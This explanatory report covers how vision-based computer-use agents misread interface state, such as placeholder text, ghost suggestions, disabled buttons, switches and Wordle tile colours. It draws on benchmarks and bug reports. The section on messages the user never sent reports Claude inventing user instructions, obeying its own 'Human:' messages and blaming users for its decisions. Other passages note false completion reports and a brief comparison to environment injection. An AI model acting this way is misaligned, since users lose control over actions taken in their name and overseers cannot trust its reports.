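# How vision agents misread interface elements, and what this does to their reliability

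## How a vision agent reads a screen and acts on it

A vision agent is an AI system that operates software by looking at screenshots and issuing clicks, keystrokes and scrolls. It uses the same windows, menus and forms as a person, so the software needs no special connection for it. Developers use vision agents to fill in forms, test web applications and gather prices or reviews from several sites. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all offer models that can work this way. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it promoted the model partly on its ability to use a computer (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*).

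An agent has to work out the interface state, which is the software's actual condition at a given moment, including whether a box is ticked, which tab is open and what text a field contains. An agent that has only a screenshot must infer this state from the picture, and can get it wrong. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a parcel to an address in London. The "City" field on the delivery form is empty, but it shows the word "London" in faint grey as an example of what to type.

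### One turn of the loop

The model acts on the computer only through a separate program, often called the harness, which takes the screenshots and moves the mouse. OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide from the time of GPT-5.4, compares the harness to the hands on the keyboard. Google's *Computer use* divides the work into four steps. The harness sends the model the task and a screenshot, the model returns an action, the harness carries it out, and the harness then sends back a new screenshot. The cycle repeats until the model returns no more actions or the harness reaches a limit.

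The picture often shrinks before the model receives it, because models accept images only up to a certain size. The sample code in Anthropic's *Computer use tool* computes the reduction like this:

scale = min(1, 1568 ÷ longer side, √(1,150,000 ÷ total pixels))

For a display of 1512 by 982 pixels, the scale is about 0.88, so a letter 12 pixels tall shrinks to a little under 11. For a 2560 by 1440 monitor, the scale is about 0.56, and the same letter shrinks to under 7. The limits vary by model. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* gives a limit of 3.75 million pixels for Claude Opus 4.7, and notes that the earlier 4.6 models silently shrink screenshots that exceed their limit, so a developer may not know how coarse the image was. The guide also warns that screenshots below 960 by 540 lose too much detail for the model to identify small elements accurately.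 Claude can "zoom" to get a crop of one region at full resolution, but it must first recognize that something may need a closer look.

After receiving the screenshot, the model usually writes some reasoning and then names an action. Google's recent models include an "intent" with each action, such as clicking a search box to type a destination. A click's coordinates refer to the screenshot, not the real screen. If the screenshot was scaled by a factor of 0.88 and Claude outputs a click at (600, 400), the harness must click at about (682, 455). Google's models give coordinates on a 1000 by 1000 grid whatever the shape of the display, so the harness must convert those too.

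Claude may return several actions in one batch, such as clicking the City field, typing "London" and requesting a new screenshot. The harness runs them in order and stops if it cannot carry one out. It does not stop if the text goes into the wrong field, because the typing itself succeeded. Google's sample code clears a field before typing in it, so an agent that mistook the grey placeholder "London" for real text would do no harm by typing over it. But if the agent decided that the field was already filled in and typed nothing, the field would stay empty.

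After each action, the agent receives a new screenshot. A screenshot taken too early shows the old state; Anthropic's sample code waits half a second after a click. Even with a new screenshot, the agent may not compare the result with what it meant to achieve. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes "acts as if its actions succeeded without explicitly checking their results", and suggests a prompt that tells it to state what each screenshot shows.

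### One field, three records

The screenshot is only one of the places from which an agent can learn about the City field. On a web page, a developer might write the field like this, following the pattern in MDN's *HTML attribute*, a reference page for web developers:

```html
<label for="city">City</label>
<input type="text" id="city" name="city" placeholder="London">
```

The browser builds the DOM, its structured record of the page's elements and their properties, from this code. For the City field, the DOM holds the placeholder "London" and, separately, an empty value. The browser also produces an accessibility tree, the structured description that screen readers use. W3C's *Accessible Rich Internet Applications (WAI-ARIA) 1.3* supplies much of the tree's vocabulary of roles, states and properties, and W3C's *HTML Accessibility API Mappings (HTML-AAM)* sets out how browsers translate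 HTML into it. The City field appears in the tree as a text box named "City" with no value. The placeholder has a separate attribute. Scheuhammer (2016), in *Use object property "placeholder-text" for MSAA+IA2 mapping of aria-placeholder*, recorded that Linux accessibility software already used the name "placeholder-text" for this attribute, and recommended the same name for Windows.

| City field | Screenshot | DOM | Accessibility tree |
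|---|---|---|---|
| Empty, with a hint | "London" in pale grey | Value empty, placeholder "London" | Text box named "City", no value, hint "London" |
| Filled in by the user | "London" in dark text | Value "London", placeholder "London" | Text box named "City", value "London" |
| Empty, with a hint but no label | "London" in pale grey | Value empty, placeholder "London" | Text box named "London", no value |

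An empty field and a full one differ only by a shade of grey in the screenshot, while the DOM has a property that distinguishes them.

The accessibility tree is less dependable than the DOM for telling a placeholder from entered text, as the bottom row of the table suggests. When a field has no label, browsers may use the placeholder as its name, which Faulkner (2015) described on a W3C mailing list as "a repair mechanism" for cases with no better source. An agent usually gets the tree as lines of text. In the sample output of Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, a search field appears as `textbox "Search docs"`, where the quoted words are the field's name. An unlabelled City field with the placeholder "London" would appear as `textbox "London"`, and an agent could mistake the name for the contents. Text that the user has typed can also be missed. DigitalA11Y's *WAI-ARIA* reported a test of a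 custom-built text box in which two screen readers announced the placeholder but not the typed text.

Some interfaces have no useful tree. A program can paint a form directly onto a canvas, but browsers expose the canvas as a graphic, so the form's fields are missing from the tree unless the developer adds them separately. *A Survey on (M)LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists further drawbacks of structured text: it is long, much of it is irrelevant to the task, and on some platforms it is incomplete or unavailable. These drawbacks are part of why researchers turned to screenshots.

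### Which products receive what

According to Anthropic's current documentation, its computer use tool, which controls a whole desktop, "works through screenshots and coordinates alone". Its browser use tool also gives Claude the accessibility tree and lets it click an element by reference instead of by position. Even with the browser tool, Claude goes back to screenshots and coordinates on canvases, remote desktops and some embedded frames. Claude Code, the company's programming agent, can read the DOM directly through a connection to Chrome.

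Google's Computer Use tool works from screenshots of browsers, phones and desktops. In Google's sample code, the harness also returns the current page's URL, but no information about the fields on the page.

OpenAI offers one toolset for screenshots with mouse and keyboard actions, and another for reading page text and using a page's controls. For GPT-6 Astra, it instead recommends that the model write short programs to operate the interface. The information available to the model then depends on the library those programs use. They can inspect the DOM with Playwright, which controls a browser, but with PyAutoGUI, which controls a desktop, the model relies on screenshots. Developers can also supply their own tools, which OpenAI says may return page information, a screenshot or both.

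OpenClaw's *Browser agent tools* describes an agent that can request either a tree of the interface or a screenshot. *Playwright MCP*, which connects language models to browsers, uses the accessibility tree instead of screenshots.

An agent that "receives page structure" may not receive the contents of each field. In one of OpenAI's samples, the harness reports a text box's role and its label, "Name", but not its value. The sample is deliberately small, and a developer could add the value with one line of code. Without that line, the page structure would show an agent that the City field exists, but not whether it is empty.

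### Placeholder text and its lookalikes

Placeholder text is a faint hint or example in an empty field, and it is not part of the field's value. People recognise it because it is pale and disappears once they start typing. According to MDN, browsers give it lower contrast so that users do not mistake the field for a filled-in one. There is no standard shade. The proposal in WHATWG's *&lt;input placeholder=""&gt;*, a 2008 mailing-list thread about adding the feature to HTML, was for grey text, with the meaning of "gray" left to the browser.

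People also sometimes misread placeholder text. In a message to a W3C list, Garaventa passed on the warning that it "may be mistaken for a pre-filled value". Hickson, the editor of the HTML standard, once answered a correspondent whose clients had phoned in despair because they thought they could no longer log in to Hotmail. The hint stayed visible after they clicked on the field, and they did not try to type.

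An inline suggestion, which programmers also call ghost text, is a faint proposed completion that becomes input only if the user accepts it. For example, when the user types "Lon", the software may add a pale "don" after the cursor. Pressing Tab typically accepts the suggestion; until then, the user has entered only three letters. The suggestion's paler shade and its position, starting exactly at the cursor, help distinguish it from typed text.

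Browsers can autofill an address from what the user entered earlier, a feature that W3C's *Common input element attributes* (2012) already described. Many browsers first preview a saved address in the form, usually in paler text or on a tinted background, while the user points at it in a menu. The preview vanishes if the pointer moves away. The browser enters "London" in the City field only when the user chooses the address.

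A prefilled value, by contrast, is real content that the software entered before the user or agent touched the field, perhaps from the last order. It normally has the same dark colour as typed text, so people recognise it by its lack of any special mark. The form will submit this value unless someone changes it.

Disabled controls are buttons or fields that are visible but do not respond, and designers usually grey them out. According to W3C's *CSS Accessibility API Mappings 1.0*, the accessibility tree should get the disabled state from the HTML, not directly from the style rules that select disabled elements. Because of disabled fields, grey text does not always mean that a field is empty. If the delivery company serves only one country, its form may show "United Kingdom" in a greyed-out Country field, which is a real value that the user cannot change, while the grey "London" one line below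 is not a value.

### Misreading, grounding error and planning error

A state misreading is a false belief about the visible interface state. On the delivery form, the agent mistakes the grey placeholder "London" for the user's entry, so it skips the City field and moves on to the postcode. Its clicks are accurate, and its plan would be sensible if the field were already filled in.

An agent makes a grounding error when it chooses the right target but clicks in the wrong place. Here the agent sees that the City field is empty and decides to fill it, but it clicks forty pixels too low and types "London" into the Postcode field.

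In a planning error, the agent reads the screen correctly and clicks where it intends to, but makes a bad decision. For example, it sees that the City field is empty but presses "Place order" anyway because it assumes the site will ask for whatever is missing.

The City field stays empty in all of these runs, so the final screen doesn't show the cause. One test is to ask what the agent would have done if someone had told it that the field was empty. The agent that misread the hint would then have succeeded, but the other two would still have failed because they already knew. The stated intents from Google's models and the summaries of Claude's reasoning give some evidence of how an agent read the screen, if they reflect what drove the action.

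Published accounts do not always separate misreadings from grounding errors. Tang and colleagues treat perception, planning and interaction as separate parts of an agent, but they group "precise identification and targeting" together when describing the weakness of general-purpose models. Anthropic's troubleshooting advice separates click errors more finely. It attributes clicks that are always off in the same direction to a harness that failed to convert coordinates, not to the model, and near misses to small targets or lost detail. For clicks on the wrong element entirely, it suggests an ambiguous instruction or "visually similar elements nearby", and such a click could be a misreading or a grounding error. A count of missed clicks is therefore a poor measure of how often agents misread a field, and it omits misreadings that lead to no click, as with the agent that saw "London".

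## Suggestion text taken for something the user entered

The agent that took the grey "London" for the user's entry mistook a proposal for a fact. An agent can also do the reverse and take a real entry for a hint, or it can turn a proposal into a real entry by pressing a key that accepts it. These confusions produce four errors:

| On the screen | What goes wrong | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholder text in an empty field | The agent takes it for a stored value | The agent skips the field, which stays empty |
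| An inline suggestion | The agent takes it for the user's own words or wish | The agent acts on something nobody asked for |
| A real value | The agent takes it for a hint | The agent adds text to the value or overwrites it |
| An inline suggestion or a menu of completions | The agent presses Tab, an arrow key or Enter for some other purpose | The suggestion becomes input |

No published study appears to have examined any of these errors separately, and there seems to be no public bug report or agent log of a vision agent mistaking suggestion text for a user's entry. The evidence comes from related failures and from products whose design makes the errors possible.

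The way researchers sort failures may be part of the reason. *HalluClear* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sorts mistakes by agents built on three vision models into eight types, none of which is specific to the contents of a field. A misread placeholder would probably fall under "element attribute", which covers mistakes about how an element looks, what it does or how to operate it. That type also includes a case where an agent clicked beside a slider instead of moving it, so a count of attribute errors would not show how many involved suggestion text.

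### A placeholder read as a stored value

Suppose the user gives the agent a full London address and asks it to complete the delivery form, where the City field shows "London" as grey suggestion text.

| Step | City field on the screen | True value |
|---|---|---|
| The form opens | "London" in grey | Empty |
| The agent decides that the city is already there and clicks the Postcode field | "London" in grey | Empty |
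| The agent types the postcode | "London" in grey | Empty |
| The agent presses "Place order" | Depends on the site | Empty |

The HTML does not mark this field as required, so the browser will submit the form without a city. The delivery company's server may still reject the order. The agent could then fill in the city, although an error message beside a field it has misread as filled may confuse it. If the server accepts the order, the agent will probably report that it entered the whole address.

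The hint causes trouble here because it matches the user's city. If the parcel were going to Leeds, the agent would still misread the placeholder, but it would see that "London" was wrong and type "Leeds", so the field would end up with the right value. Tests for this error therefore need hints that match the correct answers, because otherwise an agent could misread every field and still pass.

An agent is more likely to make this mistake when it has no address to compare against. If the user asks only for a check that the form is complete, the agent can take any plausible hint for an answer, such as a sample phone number in the right format.

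A placeholder does not always disappear when someone starts typing. On Shopify's developer forum, the user meandillar reported that the placeholders on the sign-up form stayed visible underneath the typed text. A staff member suspected that a password manager was the cause. An agent looking at such a field would see the placeholder and the entered value on top of each other.

### An inline suggestion read as the user's words

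Claude Code shows suggestions that look very much like something the user might have written. The user types instructions on an input line in a terminal, a text-only window. According to Anthropic's current documentation, when a session opens, the line shows a greyed-out example command based on files the user has worked on recently. After Claude responds, the line may show a suggestion for the user's next message, based on the conversation so far. These suggestions appear on an empty line, like placeholder text, but the user can turn them into input by pressing the right key, as with inline suggestions.

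Tab or the right arrow places the suggestion in the input line, and Enter then submits it. If the user starts typing something else, the suggestion disappears.

Suppose a user leaves for lunch and asks a vision agent to watch their Claude session and send any message they left unsent. Claude has just fixed a bug, and the input line shows the suggestion "commit this and push" in grey. The user typed nothing, but the agent believes they wrote the message and forgot to send it.

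| Step | What the agent believes | What the input line holds |
|---|---|---|
| The suggestion appears | The user typed "commit this and push" | Nothing |
| The agent presses the right arrow to move to the end of the text | The cursor has moved | "commit this and push" |
| The agent presses Enter | The user's message has gone out | Nothing, because Claude now has the message |

Pressing the right arrow turned the suggestion into entered text, which the agent had wrongly believed it already was. If the agent takes another screenshot before pressing Enter, it will see an ordinary typed message and no sign of the mistake. After it presses Enter, the session's history will contain what looks like a request from the user to publish the code.

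An agent that mistook a suggestion for entered text and pressed only Enter might have sent a message in some versions of Claude Code and perhaps done nothing in later ones. *Anthropic just released Claude Code 2.0.70*, a community post from December 2025, announced that Enter would now submit a suggestion instantly. Claude Code Digest (2026), an unofficial summary of the documentation, still described Enter that way on 31 March. By the end of May, Anthropic's *Interactive mode* had the present instructions, which are to press Tab or the right arrow first and then Enter.

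The agent could also cause trouble without touching the input line. It might push the code from another window because it thinks the user wants that, or, when the user returns, tell them they had been about to push.

Other keys work differently too. On an empty line, the left arrow opens a view of the user's agents, so an agent that pressed it to go back and correct a word in the grey text would leave the conversation.

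The agent also can't just ignore grey text in Claude Code, because messages the user has sent or queued appear in grey until Claude starts responding to them. This shows the user which messages are still waiting. An agent that treated all grey text as suggestions could miss a real instruction such as "don't push yet", or send it a second time.

Some lines mix the user's words with a suggestion. If the user types "run the tests, then /com", Claude Code may show the rest of a matching command as ghost text at the cursor, followed by a count such as "+2" if other commands match. The user has typed only three letters of the command and may want any of the matches. In Claude Code's fullscreen mode, the matches appear as a list instead, and Enter sends the text as typed. An agent that has seen one display may not recognise the other.

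Developers may miss this problem when testing an agent, because the suggestions don't always appear. Claude Code doesn't show them in plan mode, after a response that ended in an error, or when the account is close to its usage limit. If the user ignores many in a row, it shows them less often and displays a notice that ends "use one to bring them back". An agent that tends to follow on-screen text could take this notice as an instruction.

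### A program that presses Enter on any text

SciTeX publishes software that runs Claude Code unattended and answers its prompts. It comes close to this error, although it matches text instead of looking at screenshots. One rule matches any visible character after the "❯" mark at the start of the input line. According to a comment in the code, a match means that "the user has typed something but not yet pressed Enter". The program then presses Enter.

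The rule does not check the colour of the text, so a grey suggestion on that line would presumably match. Claude Code shows an example command when a session opens, which is also when the program has most of its questions to answer, such as whether to trust the current folder. No one has reported the program sending a suggestion, and with the current keys a lone Enter might have no effect. But its author assumed, as a vision agent would, that text on the input line came from the user. Makers of other developer tools have run into the same ambiguity. VS Code's *PromptInputModel*, a feature request for Microsoft's code editor, was for a way to detect ghost text in its terminal.

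### The made-up web address

The nearest documented case in a vision agent appears in an appendix by Jin and colleagues, where an agent needed to paste a web address copied earlier in the task. The agent did not recall how to paste, and the summary of its previous actions did not include the address. It typed an address that did not exist instead of stopping or going back to look. Jin and colleagues traced the invented address to text visible on the screen at the time.

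As with a misread suggestion, the agent used text that happened to be on the screen instead of information it should have taken from the task. Jin and colleagues compare this to an "environment injection attack", in which somebody plants text on a screen to steer an agent, though no attacker was involved here.

However, the cause differs from that of a misread suggestion. The agent lacked a fact and used text from the screen in its place, and Jin and colleagues classify the case as a factual error, not a perception error. They do not identify the text as a placeholder or a suggestion. The case is good evidence that text on the screen can end up in what an agent types, but weaker evidence that agents confuse grey text with entered text.

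The case also suggests that a misread suggestion would be most likely to do harm when the agent no longer remembers the right address. It then has nothing to compare with the address on the screen, and may accept a wrong one that looks plausible.

### A real value read as a hint

Suppose the user has typed "London" in the City field and asks the agent to use their saved profile to fill in any empty fields. The profile still contains an old address in Leeds. The agent takes "London" for a placeholder and types "Leeds". The result depends on whether the harness clears a field before typing.

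| Step | Value if the harness types at the cursor | Value if the harness clears the field first |
|---|---|---|
| The user has filled in the city | London | London |
| The agent clicks at the end of the field | London | London |
| The harness prepares to type | London | Empty |
| The harness types "Leeds" | LondonLeeds | Leeds |
| The agent submits the form | LondonLeeds | Leeds |

Here, clearing the field first, as Google's sample code does, deletes the user's entry and leaves only "Leeds". Nothing on the screen suggests a mistake, and the parcel goes to the old address. If the agent hadn't cleared the field, it would read "LondonLeeds", and the agent might notice the error in the next screenshot.

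*VisualWebArena* (Koh, Lo and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of web tasks that involve images, described early web agents that sometimes got stuck adding text to the same field. On the delivery form, a second attempt would turn "LondonLeeds" into "LondonLeedsLeeds". Those agents used an earlier generation of models, and the loops do not show how they interpreted the existing text. An agent might read the old text correctly but wrongly expect its typing to replace it.

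Jin and colleagues give a clearer example of an agent misjudging what had already been entered. The agent was typing a PIN, and the screen showed that three digits were in place. The next digit was 7, but the agent concluded that it still had to enter the third digit, 3. It could have avoided the mistake by checking the screen or the record of its own actions. Nothing suggests that it took the digits for a hint, but as on the delivery form, an agent that is wrong about what a field contains may add text to a value already there.

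An agent that reads a page's code can make this error too. In *Issue with agent input*, a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a user could see the text an agent had typed into an email field but could not find it in the browser's view of the HTML. A reply explained that this is normal and recommended checking the field's current value with a line of JavaScript. The HTML can keep showing a field as the developer wrote it. After the user types "London", for example, the code for the City field may still contain `placeholder="London"` and no value. An agent that reads only the HTML would then conclude that the field is empty, even though the screenshot shows the city in dark text.

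Some forms make the error easy by supplying example text as a prefilled value, though people read it as a hint. In a WordPress support thread, Starseed complained that the example text in a form did not disappear when visitors clicked on the box. They had to delete it, or the form would keep it along with whatever they typed. An agent might correctly recognise such text as an example and still go wrong by expecting it to vanish.

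In other cases, the screen is misleading. In *Issue with 'Default" value on Text Area AI Fields*, barnabyatstensul described clearing the default text from a form and pasting in something else, but the form still sent the default text to ChatGPT. The plugin's developer promised a fix. An agent that read this field perfectly would still have been wrong about what the form would send, so not every mismatch between an agent's report and the stored value is a misreading.

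### A suggestion accepted by accident

An agent can read a field correctly and still accept an unwanted suggestion. Suppose it sees that the City field is empty and types "London". The form autocompletes place names and shows a pale "derry" after the cursor. The agent presses Tab to move to the next field, as it would on most forms, but here Tab accepts the suggestion and the field now contains "Londonderry".

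| Step | City field on the screen | True value |
|---|---|---|
| The agent types "London" | "London" in dark text, "derry" in grey | London |
| The agent presses Tab | "Londonderry" in dark text | Londonderry |

Londonderry is a real city in Northern Ireland, so the entry looks plausible. If Tab also leaves the cursor in the City field, the postcode will end up there.

Accepting a suggestion can be correct. In one case that Jin and colleagues examined, the dataset's official answer was to type a whole search query, but the agent could get the same result from a suggestion already on the screen, and they counted this as valid. Accepting "Londonderry" is an error because the agent was not trying to enter the extra letters and did not detect that it had added them.

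The keys that accept a suggestion vary between products and sometimes change. Snowflake's *AI code suggestions in Workspaces (General availability)* (2026) announced in July that Tab would replace Shift+Enter for accepting AI suggestions in files of SQL, a database language. Ordinary completions in the same files now need Enter. An agent that still used Shift+Enter would insert a new line in an SQL file. In a notebook, where code sits in separate cells, it would run the current cell without the suggestion it meant to accept.

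Pressing Enter is riskier when it both accepts a suggestion and runs it. A user of Compass, a database program from MongoDB, reported typing a query and pressing Enter to run it, only for Compass to replace the query with the top suggestion and run that. To avoid this, the user had to close the list of suggestions, move the cursor or click the "Find" button. A vision agent in the same position might mistake the results on the screen for the results of its own query.

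Sometimes pressing a key does not accept the visible suggestion. In a bug report to Mozilla, a tester typed the first words of a website's name into a new chat window in Firefox, which previewed the full name. When the tester pressed Tab, the browser selected a different search from the history. In *Agent tab completion on last word, then enter for submit*, a Cursor user described pressing Tab to complete "sub" to "subscribeWithSelector" and then pressing Enter. The screen had shown the full word, but Cursor sent only "sub".

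A suggestion can also capture a key that the user meant for something else. Another Cursor thread, *"Submit with CMD+Enter" blocked by "Try Plan Mode" suggestion*, describes a shortcut that normally sends a message but switched to planning mode while Cursor was suggesting that mode. A reply called this a known bug and advised pressing the keys twice.

Claude Code has had several faults of this kind:

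- Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists an April fix for the "/resume" command, which reopens an earlier conversation. Completing the command's name with Tab had immediately opened an arbitrary conversation, when it should have shown a list to choose from.
- In June, Anthropic changed what happens when a user clicks on a command in the autocomplete menu. Claude Code now puts the command in the input line and waits for Enter. Before that, a click ran it at once.
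- Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.235 Major Updates* (2026) described a fault in the comment field of a permission prompt, where Claude Code asks whether it may edit a file. Pressing Shift+Tab should have closed the field, but it approved the edit.

None of these reports involves a vision agent. An agent that sent the same keys to the same version would get the same result, but how often agents do so is unknown. It probably depends on how they move between fields, since an agent that clicks on each field is less likely to send a stray Tab than one that moves through a form with the keyboard.

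### Messages that the user never sent

Coding agents sometimes treat text from another source as a message from the user, even when no screenshot is involved. *Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, 2026) describes Claude giving itself instructions and then insisting that they came from the user. In one case, Claude told itself that some typos were intentional, deployed the work with them, and said Dwyer had made the decision. Dwyer also cites a Reddit user whose Claude wrote "Tear down the H100 too" (the H100 is an AI chip) and then attributed the order to the user. In a third case, Claude asked whether it should commit its progress and treated its own question as approval.

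A LessWrong post, *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages*, described similar behaviour in Claude Code when it was monitoring the training of AI models. Between checks, it wrote itself messages that began with "Human:". Some of them told it to monitor the training differently, and it followed them. The post reported this behaviour with both Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

A commenter on the post described a case in which Claude offered to commit some work. After a background task finished, a new line appeared accepting the offer. The user interrupted to say they had not typed it, and Claude agreed and said it had made no changes. In the terminal, the line had the same round mark as Claude's own output, not the "❯" that marks the user's messages. Someone looking at the screen could therefore have worked out who wrote it, but Claude had the conversation as text and got it wrong.

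People disagree about the cause. Dwyer at first blamed the harness for labelling Claude's internal messages as the user's. Readers objected that the same thing happens with other models and interfaces, including ChatGPT's website, and often when a conversation is close to the maximum length the model can handle. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that a language model can in principle continue either side of a conversation, and suspected that the hidden markers separating the speakers had failed. *Cursor Responds to Ghost Messages Which Were Never Sent*, a bug report from April 2026, described the problem with several models, once after a single message, so long conversations are probably not the whole explanation. A fault in Cursor itself could account for the behavior in that report.

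In some cases, the harness was clearly at fault. In June 2026, Anthropic fixed a bug in which Claude Code treated automatic messages from scheduled tasks and other online services as keyboard input. These messages could approve actions that were waiting for the user's permission. In July, Anthropic began stating in the notices Claude receives about background tasks that no human input has occurred, to stop Claude from acting on approvals it had made up. Until April, Claude Code could also make the opposite mistake, attributing a user's message to the main AI agent if the user typed it while viewing a helper agent's work.

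A vision agent that misreads a grey suggestion believes text has been entered when it hasn't. It could often correct itself by looking more closely or checking the field's value. In the non-visual cases, the words are in the conversation, and the mistake is about who wrote them. A reliable record of where each message came from might help.

A record of how each message was entered would not catch every suggestion error. If a vision agent accepts the suggestion "commit this and push" and presses Enter, the message reaches Claude Code through the keyboard, like anything the user types. Claude Code would correctly label it as keyboard input, even though the user neither wrote it nor chose to send it.

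## Other states shown by shade, colour or position

The word "London" on the delivery form is the same whether it is a hint or an entry, and only its shade differs. Many other parts of an interface also change state without changing their text. A "Gift wrap" switch has the same label whether it is on or off, and a "Place order" button has the same label whether it is enabled or disabled. An agent can read every word on such a screen correctly and still get the interface state wrong.

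| Element | What shows its state | What the agent wrongly concludes | What it does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled button | A paler shade | The button works | Clicks it, and nothing happens |
| Text field | A cursor, and often a coloured border, when it has keyboard focus | The field is ready for typing | Types text that goes nowhere or into another field |
| Group of options | A colour, outline or tick on the selected one | The right option is already selected | Leaves the wrong one in place |
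| Switch that is on | The position of the knob and its colour | The switch is off | Clicks it and turns it off |
| Loading page | A spinner or empty grey blocks | The page is complete | Acts on content that is missing |
| Label | Its distance from the fields around it | It belongs to the neighbouring field | Enters the right text in the wrong place |

Researchers have run large tests on switches and coloured tiles. For disabled controls and keyboard focus, the evidence is a handful of individual cases.

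### Disabled buttons and inactive fields

Suppose the delivery form disables "Place order" until every required field has a value. A person sees the pale button and looks for what is missing. An agent that mistakes it for a working button clicks it, and the next screenshot shows no change. The agent may click again, or decide that the order has gone through. It can also make the opposite mistake, because designers use pale buttons for minor actions that do work, such as "Save for later". An agent that thinks such a button is disabled will give up on a step it could have finished.

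No published test seems to isolate disabled controls, but Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a related failure in *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software*. They confirmed 335 failures in 40 open-source programs that let language models operate interfaces. One of the programs, Windows-Use, kept typing after a field had stopped responding. It works without vision, so it had not misread the field's shade. Shao and colleagues attribute this to the program not checking whether its repeated actions had any effect. A vision agent that misread a disabled button could get stuck in the same way.

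Keyboard focus determines which element receives the agent's typing. A person recognises a focused text field by its blinking cursor and often a coloured border. An agent may treat a form's City field as focused because it is the next one to fill. It then types "London", and the text disappears or ends up in whichever field did have focus.

Jin and colleagues give the example of an agent that tried to enter text in a field it had not clicked. The field looked inactive on the screen, and the list of the agent's earlier actions contained no click on it, so the researchers label the case both as a misreading of the screen and as a failure to use the context. The mistake is familiar enough that *GUI-Reflection* (2025) includes it as an example when prompting a model to invent plausible wrong actions.

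Shao and colleagues found the same problem in AppAgent, a program that operates phones, which typed a message before activating the chat field. They attribute it to the software that carries out the model's actions, which should have checked that the field was ready. The model may have misread the screen, or it may not have checked whether the field was active.

Sometimes a screenshot does not show an element's state. A text cursor blinks, so a screenshot taken between blinks may not show it, and a field with no special border will then look unfocused. This is perceptual aliasing, in which two interface states look the same to the agent but call for different actions. Jin and colleagues do not count an error as a hallucination if the agent lacked the information to avoid it. In this case, though, an agent that remembered clicking on the field would still have a good clue that it was focused.

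Focus can also belong to the wrong window. Shao and colleagues describe the desktop agent UI-TARS-desktop trying to send a greeting on WhatsApp. It typed the message and clicked the send button, which was visible in the screenshot. But the agent's own small, transparent status window lay over the button and received the click, so the message was never sent.

A PIN pad poses a similar problem because its keys look the same at every step. The right key depends on how many digits have been entered, which many PIN fields show only as a row of identical dots. The agent that planned to enter the third digit again, when three were already there, had all the words and numbers it needed but had lost track of its place in the PIN. Jin and colleagues treat this as a misreading of the whole screen, since no single key or dot caused the mistake.

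### Selected options and coloured tiles

Many interfaces mark the selected option with colour. The delivery form might have two buttons, "Standard" in white and "Express" in dark blue. A person would probably guess that the blue one is selected, although with only two buttons even people can be unsure. If the user wants Express and the agent misreads it as already selected, the agent will leave it alone and the parcel will go by the slower service. If Express is selected and the agent misreads it as unselected, an extra click is usually harmless, although on a checkbox it would remove the tick.

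The most detailed study of colour is a test of OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent on Wordle, a puzzle on the *New York Times* website in which the player has six attempts to guess a five-letter word. After each guess, a green tile means the letter is in the right position, a yellow tile means it belongs elsewhere in the word, and a grey tile means it is not in the word. The letters stay as the player typed them, so only the colours give feedback.

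In *AGI Is Coming... Right After AI Learns to Play Wordle*, Shekkizhar and Cosentino (2025) ran the agent 25 times a day for eight days, or about 200 games. The agent received 1024 by 768 pixel screenshots and had to write down the colours it saw after each guess, so the researchers could compare its account with the real tiles. It solved 5.36% of the puzzles, taking an average of 3.25 guesses when it succeeded.

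The agent described the colours correctly 42% of the time after the first guess, but only 6% after the fifth. It most often misread grey tiles as yellow or green. In many games the agent saw five green tiles that were not there and concluded that it had won. This is a false completion, in which an agent reports a task as done when it is not.

In separate tests, the same agent could name the colours in simple grids and read the numbers in Ishihara plates, the dot patterns used to test for colour blindness. It could therefore tell colours apart, but not reliably while playing. After guessing "SIZES", it reported that the letters S and T were still yellow, although "SIZES" contains no T. Its first guess did contain a T, so part of the reason may be that it repeated an earlier description instead of looking at the new row.

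Misread colours were probably not the only reason for the low success rate, since the game also takes planning. The agent tended to win more often on words whose colours it read more accurately (a correlation of 0.69), but with only eight words, the correlation falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The agent in this test dates from early 2025. Shekkizhar and Cosentino noted that OpenAI had already addressed the limitation in two other models, o3 and o4-mini. *GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer agents on 34 browser games, including Wordle. It scored them from each game's internal data, so an agent could not score by wrongly believing it had won. The agents often made real progress but were far from finishing tasks reliably. They did better on games of symbolic reasoning than on those that needed good timing or navigation. The overall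 scores do not separate colour errors from bad moves, so it is unclear how much of the original problem remains.

### Switches, play buttons and sliders

A switch is a hard case because the same click turns it on or off, depending on its current state. If the user asks for gift wrap and the switch is already on, the agent should do nothing. A person can tell that it is on from the coloured background and the knob on the right, and leaves it alone. An agent that misreads the switch as off clicks it and places the order without gift wrap.

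*See, Think, Act* (Wu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 8,184 instructions to turn a setting on or off in a phone screenshot. Half of the instructions required a click. In the other half, the setting was already as the user wanted, and the right answer was to declare the task complete. An agent that clicked the right switch every time, whatever its state, would score 50%.

GPT-5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored below 40%, largely because of poor aim. When a click was needed, they almost always chose to click but hit the right place only about 20% of the time. More relevantly, all the agents tended to click even when the switch was already in the right position. Some may have misread the switch, while others may have responded to the words "turn on" without considering its state, which would produce the same click. Telling open models to pay attention to the state reduced needless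 clicks for two of them but did not solve the problem.

Qwen-2-VL-72B scored highest, at 66.42%, but it may have had an advantage because it was one of the two models that had labelled the switches as on or off. Wu and colleagues checked 200 of the labels by hand and found that 91% of the states were correct, so some answers counted as wrong were probably right.

On most media players, a triangle means that the sound is paused, because the button shows what a click will do, whereas a switch usually shows the present state. An agent that reads the triangle as "playing" may click it to stop the music and start it instead. Jin and colleagues include a misread play/pause button among their cases and classify it as an error about the button, not the whole screen, because clicking it changes the playback.

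A slider shows its value by position, and an agent can also misunderstand how to move it. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, an agent had to adjust the tint of a picture but clicked the most prominent button nearby instead of dragging the slider. In another, it clicked the brightness icon instead of tapping further along the track to raise the brightness.

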